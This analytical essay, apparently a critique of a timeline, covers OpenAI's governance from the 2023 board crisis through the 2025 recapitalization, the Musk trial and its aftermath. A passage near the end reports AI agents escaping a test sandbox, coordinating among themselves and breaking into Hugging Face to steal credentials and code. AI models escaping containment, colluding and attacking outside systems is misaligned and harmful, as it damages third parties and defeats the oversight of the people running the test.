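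Altman's defenders could also point to rivalry. In October 2023 Toner published an article that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. Sutskever considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. He also had his own grievance, believing Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. These motives may explain some of the timing, but not the misreported safety approvals, which predate the article.

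In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion and that its public statement had accurately given its reasons. It also found that the directors had moved too quickly, without warning important parties or letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

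Several of the statements that the directors had stopped trusting were about safety reviews, so the many people who took that last finding to mean that safety had nothing to do with it went too far. A board can think a model is safe and still refuse to rely on a chief executive who misreports how it was checked. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, made a similar point at the trial. He said that if Altman really had released a model without review and falsely claimed that it needed none, a nonprofit board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be harmless.

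Outsiders could also check little of the review, because OpenAI did not publish the full findings. The committee that oversaw it consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Altman later said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings, but a person with direct knowledge told the *New Yorker* that this was a lie. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence but felt too far removed to judge the investigation.

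After the review, Altman rejoined the board with three new directors. The timeline has a row on these appointments but none on WilmerHale. Altman conceded that he should have handled his dispute with one former director "with more grace and care", while Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight" should be unacceptable, according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). People on a call just after the firing remember him responding to the charge of deception with "I can't change my personality", though he does not recall saying it. At the trial he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

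### Who held the power

According to the timeline, the reversal showed that "commercial stakeholders, rather than the nonprofit board, hold effective power" over who leads OpenAI. The outcome mostly supports this, but the investors had no votes and could not remove any directors. The pressure came through the staff, whose threat to leave worked because Microsoft had made it credible. Microsoft could offer them jobs and, because it already ran the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, the means to continue their work.

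This also undercut Toner's argument, although a charity's board may indeed put its mission before its business. If nearly everyone had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have built the same technology without a charity overseeing them, so the directors could have destroyed OpenAI without stopping its work.

Employees also had a financial stake, since many held equity and were waiting for a chance to sell some of it at a valuation of about $86 billion. It is hard to know how much this influenced them. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, testified that he was not worried about his equity that weekend and that he signed the letter to save the company. Murati gave a similar reason for wanting Altman back.

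The directors' own conduct is a reason not to read the episode as a pure test of strength. They surprised the staff and Microsoft with a one-line accusation, then withheld their evidence even from the interim chief executive they had chosen. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". If the board had questioned Altman first and published its examples, it might have kept enough of the staff to survive, though Microsoft's offer would have been just as attractive. The safest conclusion, which is narrower than the timeline's, is that the nonprofit's legal authority was not enough to remove a popular chief executive when the staff had somewhere else to go and no clear reason to stay.

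### The departures of 2024

Sutskever announced his resignation on 14 May 2024. He has since said that he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company, which became Safe Superintelligence. He did not present his exit as a protest, but Leike did. On 17 May, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had much more to do and promised to do it. Leike's team had struggled to get the computing it needed for "crucial" work, according to a report reproduced by techyes. OpenAI dissolved the team and gave Leike's responsibilities to John Schulman, a co-founder. Pachocki, who had quit over Altman's firing and then returned, became chief scientist.

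A few days later, Fortune (2024) reported that about six people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received the promised 20%. Four people told the *New Yorker* that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing, and a researcher added that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving the better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputed.

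These percentages are not directly comparable. The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 300 a year later, the pledge came to 20 units, less than 7% of the later total, and OpenAI could have delivered most of them near the end of the four years. A low share after ten months therefore does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Murati's reply to Leike's complaint is more damaging. She told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If she had thought deliveries were on schedule, she would presumably have said so. Leike now calls the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool".

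Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, had resigned in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement for departing staff, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to mention that the agreement existed. Staff who didn't sign risked losing equity they had already earned, and Kokotajlo expected his refusal to cost his family about 85% of its wealth.

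The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May, the day of Leike's statement. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise. The agreements had given people who left OpenAI before then a financial reason to keep quiet, so the lack of public complaints in earlier years is weak evidence that they had none.

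The timeline has no row for any of this. Its rows for the same week cover OpenAI's deals with Reddit, the drug company Sanofi and the publisher News Corp. Kokotajlo appears only in the row on Sutskever and Leike, in a list of "safety-focused exits" with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team. But OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, which he disputed.

On 28 May OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee to review the company's safeguards within 90 days. Altman was a member, so he would help judge his own management. A week later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter claiming "a right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and to let them go public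 without retaliation if those channels failed. OpenAI pointed to its new committee and to an anonymous hotline that the board had created after the WilmerHale review. The hotline met only part of the request because the company ran it. In September OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Altman left it, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who had joined the board in August, became chair.

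Schulman left for Anthropic in August to do more hands-on alignment research, and said that OpenAI's leaders had supported such work. The timeline wrongly calls him the second "Superalignment team leader" to join Anthropic, after Leike. He took over Leike's duties only as the team was closing, and the same row later names Sutskever and Leike as its two heads. Murati resigned in September, saying she wanted time for her own exploration, and later founded Thinking Machines Lab. Neither gave safety as a reason for leaving, so grouping them with Leike and Kokotajlo in a single "exodus" overstates how many people left in protest.

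Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October. He wanted to publish more freely, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team, and Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, left soon afterwards because she saw nowhere else in the company to do that work. She told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without that work. She also dated the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, about six months later than other accounts do. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether building AI required huge amounts of computing, she agreed that commercial products did but said the mission did not necessarily need it.

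## The restructuring and the Musk trial, 2024–2026

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become an ordinary for-profit within two years. News of the planned conversion led Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, to open a review on 9 October.

OpenAI published its plan on 27 December. The capped-profit company would become a PBC that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in "health care, education, and science". Not For Private Gain, a group of former staff and advocates, opposed the plan. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that the nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder, and that the attorneys general would have lost most of their authority over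 the business. Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of OpenAI, depending on the valuation.

In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. Altman refused and offered to buy Musk's social network X for a tenth as much. Musk's offer was more than three times the reported price of $30 billion, though the two figures are not directly comparable because his offer would have bought control as well as a share of the profits. But the nonprofit's directors had a duty to get fair value, and a written offer that much higher made $30 billion hard to defend. The *Financial Times* reported that same month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to block a takeover. The timeline's row on the bid describes a plan to "merge" the nonprofit and the for-profit,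 but OpenAI planned to separate them.

Former employees and charities pressed the attorneys general to step in, and on 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC. It still planned to remove the profit caps. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California. In September OpenAI's chairman promised the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*). OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October.

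The timeline describes the recapitalization as "long-anticipated" but has no row for the December plan or the May reversal, so its readers cannot tell that the first version would have ended the nonprofit's control, or that two state officials helped change the plan.

### What the nonprofit gave up and gained

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, held 26% of OpenAI Group PBC at closing, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The further the price exceeds that mark, the more shares it receives. The Foundation's 26% stake implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion at closing, so it would have to be worth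 more than roughly $5 trillion to meet the condition, assuming it issued no new shares. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation could receive.

All owners now hold ordinary stock with no cap on returns. To see the effect in a simpler version of the earlier example, suppose one investor put in $10 million with returns capped at 100 times that amount, and only the nonprofit had any other claim.

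| Total paid to owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million | nothing | $156 million |
| $1.5 billion | $500 million | $390 million |
| $10 billion | $9 billion | $2.6 billion |

If V is the total and C is the cap, the nonprofit used to receive V − C once V exceeded C. It now receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V is about 1.35C, or $1.35 billion in this example. The Foundation does better than before if V is below that point and worse if V is above it, and the shortfall grows with V unless the warrant makes up the difference. The example ignores the warrant and the small direct stake, reportedly about 2%, that the nonprofit already held. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation with real figures because OpenAI has never published all its caps.

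OpenAI argues that the nonprofit needs money early. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" and will start with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", or protecting society from AI's risks. Under the caps, the nonprofit might have waited decades for profits that never came. OpenAI also argues that the simpler structure helps it raise capital and attract and keep staff.

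TheZvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, compares the deal to a mugging in which the mugger settles for half of the victim's money and calls this a recapitalization. On this view, the nonprofit previously held most of the profit interest in a company worth well over $500 billion. Whether it did depends on how likely enormous profits were. In 2019, OpenAI itself expected AGI to create orders of magnitude more value than the company would owe investors and staff, which supports the critics. If that forecast was right, the nonprofit traded a larger claim for a smaller one, but it got a bargain if OpenAI turns out to be an ordinarily successful company.

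Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided to keep AGI off the market. According to the timeline, those rights now run through 2032 and include models that an independent panel has verified as AGI. Microsoft's access to research methods ends when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first. Its rights no longer cover OpenAI's consumer hardware. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also gave up its position as exclusive cloud provider, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

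### The attorneys general's conditions

The attorneys general each agreed, on conditions, not to object to the recapitalization, which is narrower than the approval described in the timeline as required. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) details most of the conditions. The Foundation owns a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, and the PBC needs its written consent to change the mission, sell the business or create other shares that vote on directors.

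Under the PBC's certificate of incorporation, shareholders as well as the Foundation can remove directors. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. At closing, the other owners held 74% of the shares, so removing a director over the Foundation's opposition would have required the votes of about nine-tenths of their shares.

The most important condition is that on safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, rather than balancing it against shareholders' financial interests as they usually would. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation and can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers.

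The limits of these powers are unclear. A September 2024 board document defines the committee's authority, but OpenAI has not published it. OpenAI has also not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". Lobbying against an AI law, for example, could affect safety significantly, but the conditions do not explicitly cover it.

OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission, meet regularly with the California attorney general's office, and give the office 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control. Because the Foundation's board may give up its Class N shares, the notice would give the attorney general time to examine such a decision and, if necessary, go to court.

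Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions and judges the result "a substantial improvement" on the December plan, but still contrary to the charity's mission. The nonprofit, which used to manage the whole business, now has a veto over safety decisions and a say in who sits on the board. The PBC has adopted the Charter, including the promise to assist a safer rival, but the coalition thinks this promise does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation. The coalition also worries that the warrant, which rewards very fast growth, gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when its committee reviews a model.

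### Two boards with the same people

In October 2025 the Foundation had eight directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". But if the Foundation's directors decided that the PBC's board had put profit first, they would have to discipline themselves. The conditions require yearly training on the two sets of duties and, within a year, a second director who serves only the Foundation.

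Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. This overlooks the nonprofit board's attempt to do so in November 2023, when it fired Altman. The attempt failed within five days, which supports Weissman's conclusion better than the reason he gave. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found the new arrangement largely consistent with the old one on paper, with a nonprofit still technically in control and directors who mostly defer to Altman.

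The recapitalization settled what investors own and put the attorneys general's demands in writing. According to the timeline, it also "resolves the legal and governance tension" of the 2019 structure and closes the chapter that produced the 2023 crisis, but the governance tension remains in a different form. The same directors must now disregard shareholders' interests on safety questions and balance them against other interests on everything else. They could still force out a chief executive through their control of the PBC's board, and the staff could still threaten to leave for a competitor, the threat that defeated the board in 2023.

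The legal tension was not over either. When the timeline has it resolved, Musk's lawsuit was six months from trial.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk first sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He dropped the case in June, sued again in federal court in August, and added Microsoft as a defendant in November. His main claim at trial was breach of charitable trust, meaning that the defendants had used gifts made for a charitable purpose for private ends. He also claimed unjust enrichment and alleged that Microsoft had assisted the breach. Musk sought more than $100 billion in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

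OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations had come without conditions and that the company could not have competed with Google DeepMind as a charity. Altman accused Musk of trying to hinder OpenAI to benefit his own AI company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict form printed by The Decoder (2026) shows that they answered only the questions about time limits. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had to show that any harm occurred before 5 August 2021 for the first count, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. These dates match time limits of three, two and three years, the first two counted back from Musk's suit in August 2024 and the third from the addition of Microsoft that November.

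OpenAI had a good deal of evidence for this defence. By August 2021 the capped-profit company was more than two years old, Microsoft had publicly invested $1 billion, and Zilis had told Musk about the plan for capped returns more than three years earlier. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict at once and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

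Musk wrote that anyone following the case knew Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that the only question was "WHEN they did it!" He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and that the ruling set "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

The verdict removed the most immediate threat to the new structure but did not endorse that structure. The jury did not decide whether the founders had promised Musk a permanent charity or whether the 2019 company broke such a promise. It also had no reason to consider whether 26% was a fair price in 2025, since OpenAI's defence concerned events years earlier. The timeline has a long row on the lawsuit but none on the verdict, although its newest copy dates from four weeks after the trial.

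### OpenAI after the recapitalization

On 31 March 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round that valued it at $852 billion. New shares reduce every existing shareholder's percentage, including the Foundation's. If the whole sum bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%, as Not For Private Gain (2026) puts it, but its value rose to roughly $190 billion. The new arrangement is supposed to let the Foundation's percentage fall while the value of its stake grows.

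In June OpenAI confidentially filed papers for a stock-market listing. Fortune reported that OpenAI announced this itself because "we expect it to leak", and that it had not decided on timing. By the end of the month it was leaning toward 2027, mainly because Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, according to *New York Times* reporting summarised by The Decoder. OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, Quartz (2026) reported, so it will probably need outside money for years. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, but Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will remain in force afterwards.

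The Foundation has been slow to spend. It hired its first full-time staff in March 2026, five months after the recapitalization, and planned to give away at least $1 billion over the following year. That $1 billion is less than 1% of its holdings, while American law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5%. That rule does not apply to the Foundation, and shares in an unlisted company are harder to spend than cash. Even so, the pace fits poorly with OpenAI's argument that the nonprofit needed resources before AGI arrived, particularly as Altman said in August that by the end of the year he expected to have an internal system he would call AGI.

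Some evidence suggests that the safety committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in May that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. He is a better witness on this than most because he sits only on the Foundation's board. However, OpenAI has not published which models were involved or what worried the committee.

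On 21 July that year, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

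The power to halt a release could not have prevented this, because the harm came during testing. The committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, but the public record does not show whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them. At the trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", which is hard to reconcile with the Foundation's intended role as a check on the PBC.

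In July OpenAI appointed two more directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, to both boards. The two banks are OpenAI customers. By September, with the October deadline approaching, OpenAI had not published its first yearly report or named the second director who would serve only the Foundation.
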